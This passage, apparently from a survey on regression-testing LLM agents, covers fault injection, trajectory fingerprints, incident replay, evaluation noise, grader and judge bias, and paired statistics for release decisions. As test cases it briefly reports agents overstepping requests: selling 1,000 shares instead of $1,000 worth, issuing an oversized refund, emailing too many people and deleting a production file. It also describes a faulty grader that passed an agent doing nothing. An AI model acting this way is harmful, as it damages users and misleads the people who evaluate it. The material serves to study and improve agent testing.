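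In the main analysis, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of these, the agent never saw the unchanged reservation, and in 27 it saw the reservation only after relying on the report. In the remaining 17, it had already seen the reservation and relied on the report anyway. A pass/fail score would count all 101 as the same failure. An agent that never checks the reservation needs a step that makes it read the reservation again, but that step won't help an agent that ignores what it reads.

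Results varied widely by model. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not see the evidence in any of its 30 runs, while GPT-5.6 Luna saw it in time in all 29 of its runs. The harness also affected results. In a separate comparison, removing a cue to reread the reservation raised the number of runs that relied on the false report from 76 of 115 to all 115.

A component test could give the model the contradictory reservation and check whether it notices the problem. This would measure how the agent uses evidence, but only a complete run can show whether it looks for any. He et al. also found that when the same fault was repeated, whether the agent saw the evidence in time, too late or never varied between runs in 11 of 89 combinations of task and model. A tester therefore has to check each trajectory for when the agent saw the evidence, and can't infer it from the fault.

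### Behavioural fingerprints

In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) proposes mutating any part of an agent and rerunning the whole workflow. The 12 kinds of mutation include swapping a word in the prompt for a synonym, deleting an instruction, removing a tool, misdescribing a tool, changing the model and cutting off part of the context. A mutant counts as killed if the verdict changes, the pass rate changes significantly, or the agent's behaviour shifts with no change in the pass rate.

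To measure behaviour, Bhardwaj turns each trajectory into a fingerprint of 14 numbers. They cover how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it met errors and recovered, and what the run cost. Hotelling's T² test then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions:

T² = [n_b n_c / (n_b + n_c)] (f_b − f_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f_b − f_c),

where n_b and n_c are the numbers of baseline and candidate runs, f_b and f_c are the average fingerprints, and S measures how much the numbers vary, separately and together, between runs of the same version. A large T² means that the averages differ by more than this variation would explain.

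The experiments covered five models, three kinds of task and 7,605 runs, and cost $227. Fingerprints detected 86% of behavioural changes with about 20 runs per check, while pass/fail testing detected none, even with 100 runs.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds. Every model passed every task throughout, so the pass/fail test was right to report no fall in the pass rate. Bhardwaj acknowledges this and describes experiments with injected regressions as "in preparation". The description of the experiment mentions no deliberate change to the agents, so it isn't clear what the fingerprints detected. The results also omit the false alarm rate. Without it, the detection rate means little, because a test that always reported a change would detect 100% of them. The runs were also short, with four of the five models averaging under 150 tokens per run, so the results may not carry over to agents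 that work through dozens of steps.

### When a changed trajectory means worse work

Suppose the shop's fingerprint had only one number, the count of tool calls. The baseline averages 6.0 calls and the candidate 5.0, with a standard deviation of 1.2 and 20 runs each. Then T² = 10 × (1.0 / 1.2)² = 6.9, well above the 4.1 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the agent has clearly changed. But T² is the same whether the candidate dropped a duplicate search, which makes it cheaper to run and just as good, or the identity check, which makes it dangerous.

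Some evidence on how behaviour relates to success comes from Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*. The study used about 7,000 runs in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. Lee defined a task's usual tools as those used in more than half of its successful runs, and scored each run by

tools in both sets / tools in either set.

Lee then looked at 488 cases in which the same model had both succeeded and failed at the same task. Successful runs scored only 0.060 higher on average. On a task with five usual tools, using one extra tool lowers the score by 0.17, nearly three times that gap. A difference in tools is therefore weak evidence that any single run failed.

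The gap also appeared late in the runs and was indistinguishable from zero at the halfway point. Lee concludes that gradual drift away from the usual tools causes failure, but an agent may instead start trying unusual tools because its attempt has already gone wrong. The pattern could be useful in either case. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs furthest from the usual tools at the three-quarter mark would raise those runs' success rate by 8.8 percentage points.

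A changed fingerprint is thus a good reason to read some trajectories before a release, but is not enough reason to block it unless the change is in a number that matters in itself, such as cost. For example, a fingerprint would have revealed a clear regression in the Qwen Code release that raised token use by 182%. For required steps, a direct check on the trajectory is better than a fingerprint, because it can fail the run that skipped the identity check and pass the one that skipped a duplicate search.

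### Artificial faults and real ones

All these experiments assume that tests that catch artificial faults also catch real ones. For ordinary software, the evidence is mixed. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites research in which carefully chosen mutants predicted well how many real faults a test suite would find, and another study that concluded mutants may be a poor substitute for real faults. According to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), standard mutants may include too many simple mistakes in arithmetic or logic and too few faults in algorithms. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) calls the question unsettled for neural networks, partly because real faults are hard to reproduce. One earlier project reproduced only 52% of the faults in curated collections.

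There is even less evidence for agents, but Zhang and colleagues report a small test. They restored two real bugs from their agent's history, one that rejected legitimate questions as off-topic and one that lost track of an item the customer had picked earlier. Neither bug changed the score of any group, so the suite missed both, although it had caught all seven artificial faults. Two bugs are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but the researchers had put the artificial faults in parts they already tested, while the real bugs were in behaviour that no case covered.

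Fault injection also leaves out the most awkward kind of regression, in which a component improves but the agent gets worse. A deliberately broken component performs badly on its own task, so a sensible component test should fail. The shop's new retriever passed its component test because it retrieved better, yet it made the agent worse. To include such cases, an experiment would have to inject changes that improve a component's own score and then measure task success, and none of these experiments did.

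### What stored trajectories can show

Recorded failures actually happened. A team can search its stored trajectories for refunds issued without an identity check, or run a new grader over them, at almost no cost. Bhardwaj reports 94% detection by this method with no new runs. But those trajectories came from existing versions, and Bhardwaj notes that a test for regressions needs runs of the new version. Stored baseline runs can halve the cost of a comparison, but they can't show how the model would have responded to a prompt it never received.

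A recording can still supply a situation for testing a change. Kohl and colleagues suggest turning a customer's complaint into a test that fails on the current agent, then changing the agent until it passes. For a long conversation, they script the model's first replies to bring the agent to the right point, then let the real model take over. In one test of a driver's assistant, scripted replies cover the greeting and a scan of the car. The customer then asks for winter tyres, and the test checks that the agent looked up free appointments and booked one with the right reason. The test ignores the wording of the reply, so the same check works in German or Chinese.

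Scripts like these take time to write, and they can differ from what happened. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses recorded replies instead. Its software saves the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision that the developer marks. In a full replay, every marked call returns its recorded output, so only the ordinary code between the calls runs again. In a cut-point replay, the developer chooses which calls to run again.

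In one incident, a customer wants to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, but the trading agent sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The developer adds a limit to the order tool and replays the incident.

| Call | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides what to sell | Recording | The same mistaken order for 1,000 shares |
| The order tool | Runs anew, with the new code | The tool compares the order with the limit and blocks it |
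| The model responds to the result | Runs anew | A reply based on the blocked order |

The test passes if the tool blocks the order. It fails on the old code because the tool sells the shares again. The first model call comes from the recording, so the model can't happen to get the order right this time, which would hide the fault. With a real order tool, the replay would have to run against a dummy market.

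### What six incidents can establish

Chawla and Koul built six such incidents, including an oversized refund, an email to too many people and a deleted production file. In all six, the test failed on the old code and passed on the corrected code and a harmless edit. A comparison method that took every result from the recording failed all three versions in every incident, because it never ran the tool's new code.

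They also made 192 mutants of the corrected tools. The cut-point tests killed 51 and the comparison method killed none. Of the 141 survivors, 110 made no difference on the recorded input, and the other 31 changed only details that the test didn't check, such as a status label. No survivor allowed the recorded unsafe action. But each recording contains only one input, so a test based on an order for 1,000 shares can't show whether the limit also works for an order just above it.

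These results show that the method works as designed, but not how often it would catch real regressions, because the researchers wrote the incidents, the corrections and the tests together. Even if the six incidents had been a random sample of real failures, catching all six would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 54%. The agents had only three steps each, and a fixed program replaced the model, so the experiment did not include the variation that makes real agents hard to test.

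The comparison method was also a weak baseline. A plain component test that called the order tool with 1,000 shares would probably have caught the same fault. Chronicle makes such a test easier to create because the inputs come from the incident. It also runs the steps that follow, which would matter more if a real model had to respond to the blocked order.

### When a replay stops being valid

A replay is valid only if the new version would have received the same results as those recorded. Chronicle finds each result by the call's name and its position among calls with that name, so the third order lookup in the replay receives the result of the third recorded order lookup. If the new version makes more or fewer of these calls than were recorded, the replay stops with an error and the team has to record the run again.

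Chawla and Koul acknowledge that this check misses calls made in a different sequence but the same number of times. A changed input could be just as harmful. If the new version requested a different order number, a replay that matches calls only by name and count would return the old order's details, and the test would continue with information about the wrong parcel. A careful test should compare each call's input with the recorded one and stop at the first difference that matters. Even when the call is identical, the recorded result can be out of date if it depends on something outside the input, such as the time or a changing database.

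Replay is well suited to testing a code change behind one tool, because the change usually doesn't affect the steps before the tool is called. A new prompt or model can change any step, including the first. If the candidate chose the recorded action 90% of the time at each step, only 35% of runs would still match the recording after ten steps. Even an unchanged agent would often diverge from the recording, because its choices also vary.

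To try a new prompt, the shop could restore the recorded conversation up to the customer's last message before the failure, then run the rest live with a dummy refund tool. This tests the prompt on a real situation, though one the old prompt helped create. Running the model live also means its output can vary, so the agent might avoid the failure on the first attempt and repeat it on the second.

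## How much results vary when nothing has changed

Wiedmann and colleagues found in their reruns that an identical agent may finish one time and not the next. Critics say whole-system tests are too noisy to guide a release. A team can measure the noise in its own tests with an A/A test, which compares a version with itself, so that any difference is a false alarm.

### Comparing an agent with itself

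Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, ran A/A tests, which compare groups that used the same system, on logs from SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent. The logs covered 8,537 turns of conversation with 1,136 users. They randomly split the users in half 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven measures, such as failure rate and response time. A standard test that treated every turn as independent gave at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, compared with about 30% expected from seven independent measures. The rate was higher because turns from the same user resemble each other, so a few heavy users can shift the results for a whole half.

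Ren and Ahn then treated each user as one unit and set new thresholds on half of the splits. On the other half, the false alarm rate was 4.5%. All the splits drew on the same users, so the rate could be higher in another month. The stricter test also misses more real increases in failures. SharpInsight normally fails on 3.6% of turns. When the researchers planted extra failures in the logs, that rate had to rise by 3.2 percentage points before the test detected the increase 80% of the time.

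Running the same agent through the same tasks several times offline shows how much its results vary. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The study combined three models, two harnesses and two randomness settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations through the full set ten times, for 60,000 runs in all. The same agent's best and worst passes through the set differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation between passes was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

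With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an unchanged agent's scores on two passes through the tests would differ by three points or more about one time in six. The shop's test set has only 200 tasks. If its agent varies as much on each task, a gap that large would appear more than a third of the time, so the candidate's three-point deficit is weak evidence of a regression.

### Variation between tasks and between runs

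A score from one pass is uncertain for two reasons. The agent may be lucky or unlucky on a given task, and the team may have picked easy or hard tasks. If p_i is the chance of success on task i, and p̄ is the average over N tasks, the two parts add up:

p̄(1 − p̄) / N = [average of p_i(1 − p_i)] / N + [variance of the p_i] / N.

The first term on the right is the variation between runs, and the second is the variation between tasks. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' combinations, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the 500 tasks. The left side gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and the measured standard deviation between passes was 1.5 points. Squaring both shows that variation between runs made up about half the total variance. For Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% in another harness, it made up about a quarter. Both shares are rough because they rest on ten passes.

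*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation, the share of variance due to differences between tasks. Here it would be about 0.5 for the first agent and 0.75 for the second. More runs reduce only the variation within tasks, so the second agent's developers would gain more from writing new tasks.

### The chance that every run succeeds

An average success rate doesn't show how dependable an agent is on any one task. A measure called pass^k is the chance that k independent runs of a task all succeed, which is p^k for a task with a success rate of p. If the shop's agent handles a certain refund correctly 90% of the time and eight customers ask for it, the chance that all eight get the right result is 0.9^8, or 43%.

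Pass^8 can change with the mix of task difficulty even when the average success rate stays the same. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest. Its average is 90%, and its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸) / 2, or 58%. If it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth, its average and pass^8 are both 90%. For an agent with a 90% average, pass^8 is lowest, at 43%, when the success rate is the same on every task. It is higher when success rates vary because the failures are concentrated on fewer tasks.

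Real agents are very uneven. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance on every task, its pass^5 would be 0.5%. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 15.5%. For Devstral-2 the figures are 10% and 49.1%. They estimated pass^k from m runs of each task, of which c succeeded, by averaging

C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Nine successes in ten runs give 9/45, or 20%, for k = 8. Raising the observed 90% to the eighth power would give 43%, but on average that shortcut overstates pass^k because it ignores the uncertainty in the observed rate.

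In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured consistency more directly by running 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. Their score is the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was low for every model, and small models often matched or beat large ones. The true values are probably lower still, because five runs can't split evenly, so a task with a true success rate of 50% scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

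### Randomness at temperature zero

A model normally chooses each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable token. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, and results still varied. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can change which one the model chooses.

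In one pair of runs from Bjarnason and colleagues, a model at temperature zero wrote the same 93 tokens about a software issue. One run then continued "Let me search", searched a single file, and put its correction in the wrong place. The other continued "Let me check", searched the whole directory, and solved the task.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread between passes in any of the six pairings of model and harness. In one harness, it also lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. A team that tests at temperature zero but serves customers at a higher temperature may therefore be testing a noticeably different agent without getting more repeatable results.

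### Computing resources and time limits

The scores of agents that write and run code also depend on the machine they use. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares Terminal-Bench 2.0 results under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no limit. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

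Crashes explain only part of that gain. Tripling the limit cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% but didn't detectably change the success rate, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost four points, because agents could now install large packages and run heavy tests. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the success rate by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each.

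Anthropic also names time limits as a factor. Its engineers noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly at busy hours, but they did not measure the effect. They advise treating leaderboard gaps below three points with suspicion unless the set-ups match.

Infrastructure trouble can also remove tasks from a test. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated two of its models. If an agent solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%. A team comparing two versions should at least leave out the same tasks for both.

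### A grader that passed an agent for doing nothing

An A/A test won't reveal a faulty grader, because the fault affects both sides equally. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) shows how large such a fault can be. τ-bench's grader finds the correct final state for a task by running a reference solution in the database that the agent used, and it doesn't restore the database afterwards. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own score, because the grader records the agent's result first. But Chen's harness scored each run separately after the conversation had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself, and an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

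Chen measured the consequences of the side effect, which other developers had already reported. The data were 4,320 runs covering 30 retail tasks, four agents, six models playing the customer, two customer languages and three repetitions. Chen replayed each run's recorded tool calls on a clean database, and all 33,402 tool results matched the recordings. Overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

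| Agent | Faulty grader | Corrected | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | −33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | −24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | −33.1 |

The correction also changed the ranking. DeepSeek had led Qwen3.7-Plus by 0.3 points, which could be chance, but after the correction it was 8.8 points behind (interval 2.0 to 15.6). The two leading Qwen agents were still too close to separate. More runs with the faulty grader would have made the estimates more precise without correcting the scores.

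Chen also wrote eight checks for graders. Five concern the state of the environment. For example, scoring a run must not change the database, and scoring it twice must give the same result. The other three use known answers. A run that does nothing must fail, while the reference solution and a correct answer in another accepted format must pass. Chen planted faults in the graders for τ-bench's two domains and for a synthetic one. In 57 combinations of fault and grader, the fault demonstrably changed the grader's behaviour. The checks caught 54 of these and flagged nothing in the repaired grader. They missed one fault, which hid errors that occurred during scoring, in all three graders.

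Chen wrote both the faults and the checks, so catching 54 of the 57 faults doesn't predict how many unknown faults the checks would find. All the checks missed a real weakness in τ-bench's grader, which accepts a required number when it appears inside a longer one. Chen also couldn't apply the method to a second benchmark, because outside code couldn't reconstruct the correct final state. Still, the simplest check takes little work for any team. The shop could grade a dummy agent that only says goodbye and confirm that it fails every task that requires an action.

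Chen also varied the language of the set-up and counted collapses, in which an agent sends at least five almost empty replies in a row. One agent collapsed in 9.8% of retail runs when its policy, tool descriptions and error messages were in English. Translating all three into Chinese cut this to 1.8%, and translating only the tool descriptions cut it to 0.6%. Chen ran these versions at different times, so an unannounced change to the provider's model could explain part of the difference. Switching the simulated customer's language from English to Chinese raised the collapse rate from 6.5% to 13.1% in retail runs but lowered it from 9.7% to 4.3% in airline runs.

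Faulty tasks are a related problem. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are broken. If 30% of the tasks are impossible for both versions of an agent, a five-point improvement on the rest raises the overall score by only 3.5 points.

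### Judges that treat two versions differently

A judge's bias does little harm to a comparison if it affects both versions equally, but it can distort the result if it favours one of them. Suppose the shop's baseline and candidate both succeed on 70% of tasks, and an LLM judge accepts 90% of each version's successes. It also accepts 30% of the baseline's failures, but 50% of the candidate's because the candidate's failures are better written. The judge would then pass the baseline on 72% of tasks and the candidate on 78%, although both succeed equally often.

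Baseline: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 72%

Candidate: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 78%

The candidate appears six points better, and a larger test would make this false gain look more certain.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports this pattern in real data. Three LLM judges assessed fixes for 250 software issues written by 35 configurations of one coding agent, and the projects' own tests served as the reference for whether each fix worked. Li had each judge compare 20 pairs of successive versions. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judge's errors detectably distorted the comparison beyond what its general inaccuracy would explain. The judges were 21 to 26 points more likely to accept failed work from the stronger half of the configurations than from the weaker half, and on average they overstated the newer version's gain by 2.8 points.

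In 11 of the 60 cases, the judge and the tests led to different release decisions, usually because the judge found an improvement when the tests were inconclusive. That count is no evidence that the judge's bias depends on the version, because simulated judges whose errors did not depend on the version disagreed with the tests about a third of the time. The individual errors are more worrying. The tests showed that one change lowered the share of solved issues by 0.4 points, but two judges scored it as a gain, one of 8.0 points and the other of 9.6.

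Li's most extreme case comes from τ-bench's retail tasks. GPT-4o scored 9.0 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet when graded on the final state of the database, but 17.8 points above it when GPT-6 Sol was the judge. The policy forbids calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, while GPT-4o broke it in only 43% of its successful ones. The judge cited the rule in nearly a third of the cases where it rejected a successful Claude conversation. The judge was arguably right about the policy, which the database check doesn't cover, so a team has to decide whether such a rule matters before it chooses a grader.

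Correcting the judge's verdicts with its error rates on the previous version raised the average error in the coding comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Li recommends labelling a sample of current outputs from both versions instead. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval by only about 5%.

### Simulated customers and real ones

In customer-service tests, the score depends partly on which language model plays the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's average success rate over three passes ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

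People then played the customer on 18 tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rates with a simulated customer were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With participants in the United States, average success was 45.2%, about five points below the simulated average of 50%. Errors were larger at particular success levels, and they went in both directions. On tasks that the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Part of the first gap is due to selection, since the agent may have failed a task five times out of five through bad luck. The average gap between simulated and human results also varied by dialect, from 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English to 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

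*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative. They supplied all their details early, rarely seemed unsure and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. The best simulated user scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of resemblance to real users, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

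Both studies kept the agent fixed, so they don't show how often a simulated customer would favour the wrong version, but it could easily happen. For example, if the shop's candidate stopped asking for the order number, a simulated customer who always volunteers it would hide the regression. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes newer work on this problem, including CUE, a method that checks whether simulated users reproduce the successes and failures of real conversations.

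### What side-by-side runs remove

A single pass through the tasks can't show whether a gap of two or three points between versions is real. Random variation between runs of the same task is the easiest source of error to reduce. Averaging ten passes lowers a standard deviation of 1.5 points to about 0.5, although it costs ten times as much. Differences in difficulty between tasks largely cancel when both versions attempt the same ones. The effects of slow servers and differences between machines also tend to cancel if the team alternates baseline and candidate runs on the same hardware.

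Some errors remain because they affect the two versions differently. Even identical memory limits can cause such an error if the candidate installs a large package that the baseline doesn't need, so the test should use the agent's production limits. The shop also needs people to grade a sample of both versions' conversations to check for biased judges, and to play the customer in some tests to check for unrealistic customers.

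## Comparing a candidate with its baseline

A release decision needs an estimate of how much better or worse the candidate is than the baseline, and a rule for acting on that estimate. Before the first run, the team should decide how it will get both.

### Setting up the comparison

The team first records each version's exact model, prompts, search index, tools and settings, and changes none of them until the test is over. The grader and the simulated customer must stay the same too. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, kept one model's answers to a set of maths problems and changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from the text. Measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

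The team then lists every difference between the two versions. If the shop's candidate has both a new retriever and a reworded refund rule, the comparison measures only their combined effect.

The tasks should resemble the requests the agent receives, with extra tasks for rare but dangerous kinds of request, such as large refunds. When the team calculates the overall score, it can weight each kind by its share of real traffic.

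Baseline and candidate runs alternate, and each run starts from a restored database. Graders receive the results in random order without version labels, so they cannot favour the new version just for being new. A judge can still prefer one version's writing style, as Li found.

The team also has to write down the decision rule before the first run. The rule specifies the main measure, the largest acceptable fall in that measure, the number of tasks, how to treat crashes and timeouts, and what to do if the result is unclear. Without such a rule, a team that wants to ship can rerun a disappointing test or switch to whichever measure improved.

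### What the comparison estimates

Let μ_B(x) and μ_C(x) be the chances that the baseline and the candidate succeed on task x. The comparison estimates

effect = average over tasks x of [μ_C(x) − μ_B(x)].

Whether a candidate beats its baseline depends on which tasks count and how much. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) discusses two coding agents that solved 79.2% and 78.8% of 500 software issues, a difference of two issues. Their order could change if every software project counted equally instead of every issue. Similarly, the shop could count every conversation equally or weight each by the money at stake. The shop needs live data to tell whether a gain on its tasks carries over to real customers.

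A further problem with a new component is that the agent may not use it. Suppose the shop adds a skill, a file of instructions on warranty claims that the agent can load when it needs them. The prompt always includes the skill's name and a short description. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) separates the effect of making a skill available from the effect of loading it. The release decision depends on the effect of availability, which the shop can measure by running the agent on all tasks with and without the skill. That effect includes any harm or benefit from the description in conversations where the agent never loads the file. If only the description helped, making the skill available would improve results even though loading the file had no effect.

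Comparing the runs in which the agent loaded the skill with the runs in which it didn't can mislead, because the agent chose when to load it and may have done so mostly on hard tasks. Pairing each run that loaded the skill with a run of the same task without the skill removes the difference in difficulty, but some bias can remain. In an example from Zhang, every task has a 50% chance of success with or without the skill, and the agent happens to load the skill in exactly the runs that succeed. Those runs succeed 100% of the time and the independent runs paired with them succeed 50% of the time, so the skill appears to add 50 percentage points. In the runs where the agent didn't load the skill, it appears to subtract 50 points. Only the average over all tasks gives the correct effect, which is zero.

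To measure the effect of loading the skill, the shop could save conversations just before the agent loads it. The shop would then continue each conversation once with the file and once without, keeping the description and the remaining budget the same.

### Pass and fail results on the same tasks

When both versions attempt each task once, there are four possible outcomes. The shop's test of its new retriever gave these counts.

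| | Candidate succeeded | Candidate failed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline succeeded | 134 | 14 |
| Baseline failed | 8 | 44 |

McNemar's test uses only the 22 tasks on which the versions differed. If the versions are equally good overall, each of these tasks is as likely to be a loss as a gain. The chance of 14 or more losses among the 22 is then 14%, so the test doesn't show a regression at the usual 5% level.

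The shop can also put an interval around the three-point fall. If d is the share of tasks that changed verdict and e is the fall, the standard error over n tasks is

√[(d − e²) / n] = √[(0.11 − 0.03²) / 200] = 2.3 points.

The 95% interval runs from a fall of 7.6 points to a gain of 1.6.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend the one-sided McNemar's test for checking whether an engineering change has made a model worse. They show that, with accuracy near 50% and 10% of answers switching between right and wrong, a team that treated the paired scores as independent would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 and overlook real regressions.

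Some or all of the 14 losses may be due to chance rather than the new retriever. If both versions have a 50% chance of passing a task, a single pair of runs will show a loss a quarter of the time. More runs don't easily solve this. Zhang calculates that if both versions have a 50% chance on every task and each gets three attempts per task, the candidate will do worse than the baseline on about 34% of tasks.

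Two models with the same score can also behave differently. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons, each between a language model and a compressed copy that stores its numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run. The share of questions that switched between right and wrong was typically about five times the change in the score. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

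### How many tasks a comparison needs

The number of tasks depends on the smallest fall that the team wants to detect and on how often the versions disagree:

n = (z_a + z_b)² (d − e²) / e²

Here z_a sets the risk of a false alarm and z_b sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real fall of size e. For a one-sided 5% risk and 80% power, z_a is 1.645 and z_b is 0.842. If 15% of tasks change verdict and the team wants to detect a three-point fall, then

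n = 6.18 × (0.15 − 0.0009) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,020 tasks.

Running each version once on each task takes about 2,040 runs. If the two versions ran on separate sets of tasks, with success rates near 70%, each would need about 2,900 tasks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares the two approaches on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. Testing both models on the same questions typically required fewer than half as many questions as testing them on separate sets.

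The table gives the number of tasks for other cases, with the same false-alarm risk and power.

| Tasks that change verdict | 1-point fall | 3-point fall | 5-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,090 | 340 | 120 |
| 15% | 9,270 | 1,020 | 360 |
| 30% | 18,540 | 2,050 | 740 |

The shop needed far more than 200 tasks. With 11% of tasks changing verdict, its test had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true three-point fall. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) works out a similar case, in which 35 of 200 questions changed verdict. A two-sided test had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was 8.3 points or more.

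Kotawala found that three of five standard formulas and programs return the number of questions needed for unpaired samples. Users may then try to correct that number for pairing, a common shortcut that gives the wrong answer. In one example, the obvious correction gives 515 questions when the right answer is 1,028.

A team seldom knows in advance how many tasks will change verdict. It can make a rough estimate from earlier releases and update it partway through. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes how clinical researchers do this. They count the pairs with different outcomes without learning which treatment did better, then recalculate the sample size. The shop could have a script report only that 40 of the first 200 tasks changed verdict, and the team would then plan for 20% rather than 15%.

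### Repeated runs of the same tasks

A team with few tasks can run each one several times. It then calculates one difference per task, D_i, which is the candidate's share of successful runs on task i minus the baseline's. The estimated effect is the average of the D_i. Its standard error, clustered by task, is the standard deviation of the D_i divided by √n, where n is the number of tasks.

Counting every run as a separate observation gives false precision. With r runs of each version per task, the variance of D_i is

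v + w / r,

where v is the variance of the true effect between tasks and w is the run-to-run variance of the two versions together. Suppose v is 0.03 and w is 0.12, so that one run each gives a variance of 0.15, as in the example above. With five runs each on 200 tasks, the correct standard error is 1.6 points. Treating the results as 1,000 independent pairs would give 1.2.

Repeats reduce only w / r, so a test with more repeats needs fewer tasks but more runs in total. If each version runs each task five times instead of once, detecting a three-point fall takes about 370 tasks instead of 1,020, but 3,700 runs instead of 2,040. Repeats are most useful when good tasks are scarce, or when the team wants to know how dependable the agent is on each task.

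Tasks can also be too alike. If the shop writes ten tasks from one template, a change that breaks one may break them all, so the team should treat the ten as one cluster. Kotawala examined nine pairs of neighbouring models in a top-ten ranking based on 12,032 questions. Four of the gaps were too small for the benchmark to establish reliably. When the calculation treated questions on the same subject as a cluster, six gaps were too small.

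### Why "no significant drop" is not enough

A test with few tasks rarely finds a statistically significant drop. If a team may release any candidate that shows no such drop, it can pass a bad one by running fewer tasks. The shop's candidate would pass under this rule, even though the data are compatible with a drop of more than seven points.

*AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj's testing framework, also requires that the test be large enough to detect a fall that matters before it passes a candidate with no significant fall. This is better, but a harmful candidate can still pass. Suppose the shop runs 1,020 tasks and the candidate loses 86 and gains 67. The candidate passes because the fall of 1.9 points is not significant and the test had 80% power to detect a three-point fall. Yet the true fall could plausibly be as large as 3.9 points.

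The framework's rule for failing a candidate also has less than its planned power, contrary to one of the paper's theorems. The rule requires the observed fall to be both statistically significant and at least as large as the smallest fall that matters, which is three points here. A candidate that is exactly three points worse will show a fall that large only about half the time, so the test will fail it only about half the time, however many tasks it uses.

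A non-inferiority test repairs the problem by reversing the burden of proof. The team chooses a margin m, the largest fall it would accept, and the candidate passes only if

observed fall + 1.645 × standard error < m.

Under this rule, a candidate whose true fall equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing, and an inconclusive test can no longer lead to a release. For the shop's 200 tasks, the left side is 3 + 1.645 × 2.3 = 6.8 points, so the candidate fails with a three-point margin.

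The required number of tasks depends on the candidate's true fall t:

n = (z_a + z_b)² (d − t²) / (m − t)²

With a three-point margin, 15% of tasks changing verdict and 80% power, a candidate that is as good as the baseline needs about 1,030 tasks. In a test of that size, it passes if its net loss is ten tasks or fewer. A candidate that is one point better needs about 580 tasks, and one that is a point worse needs about 2,320.

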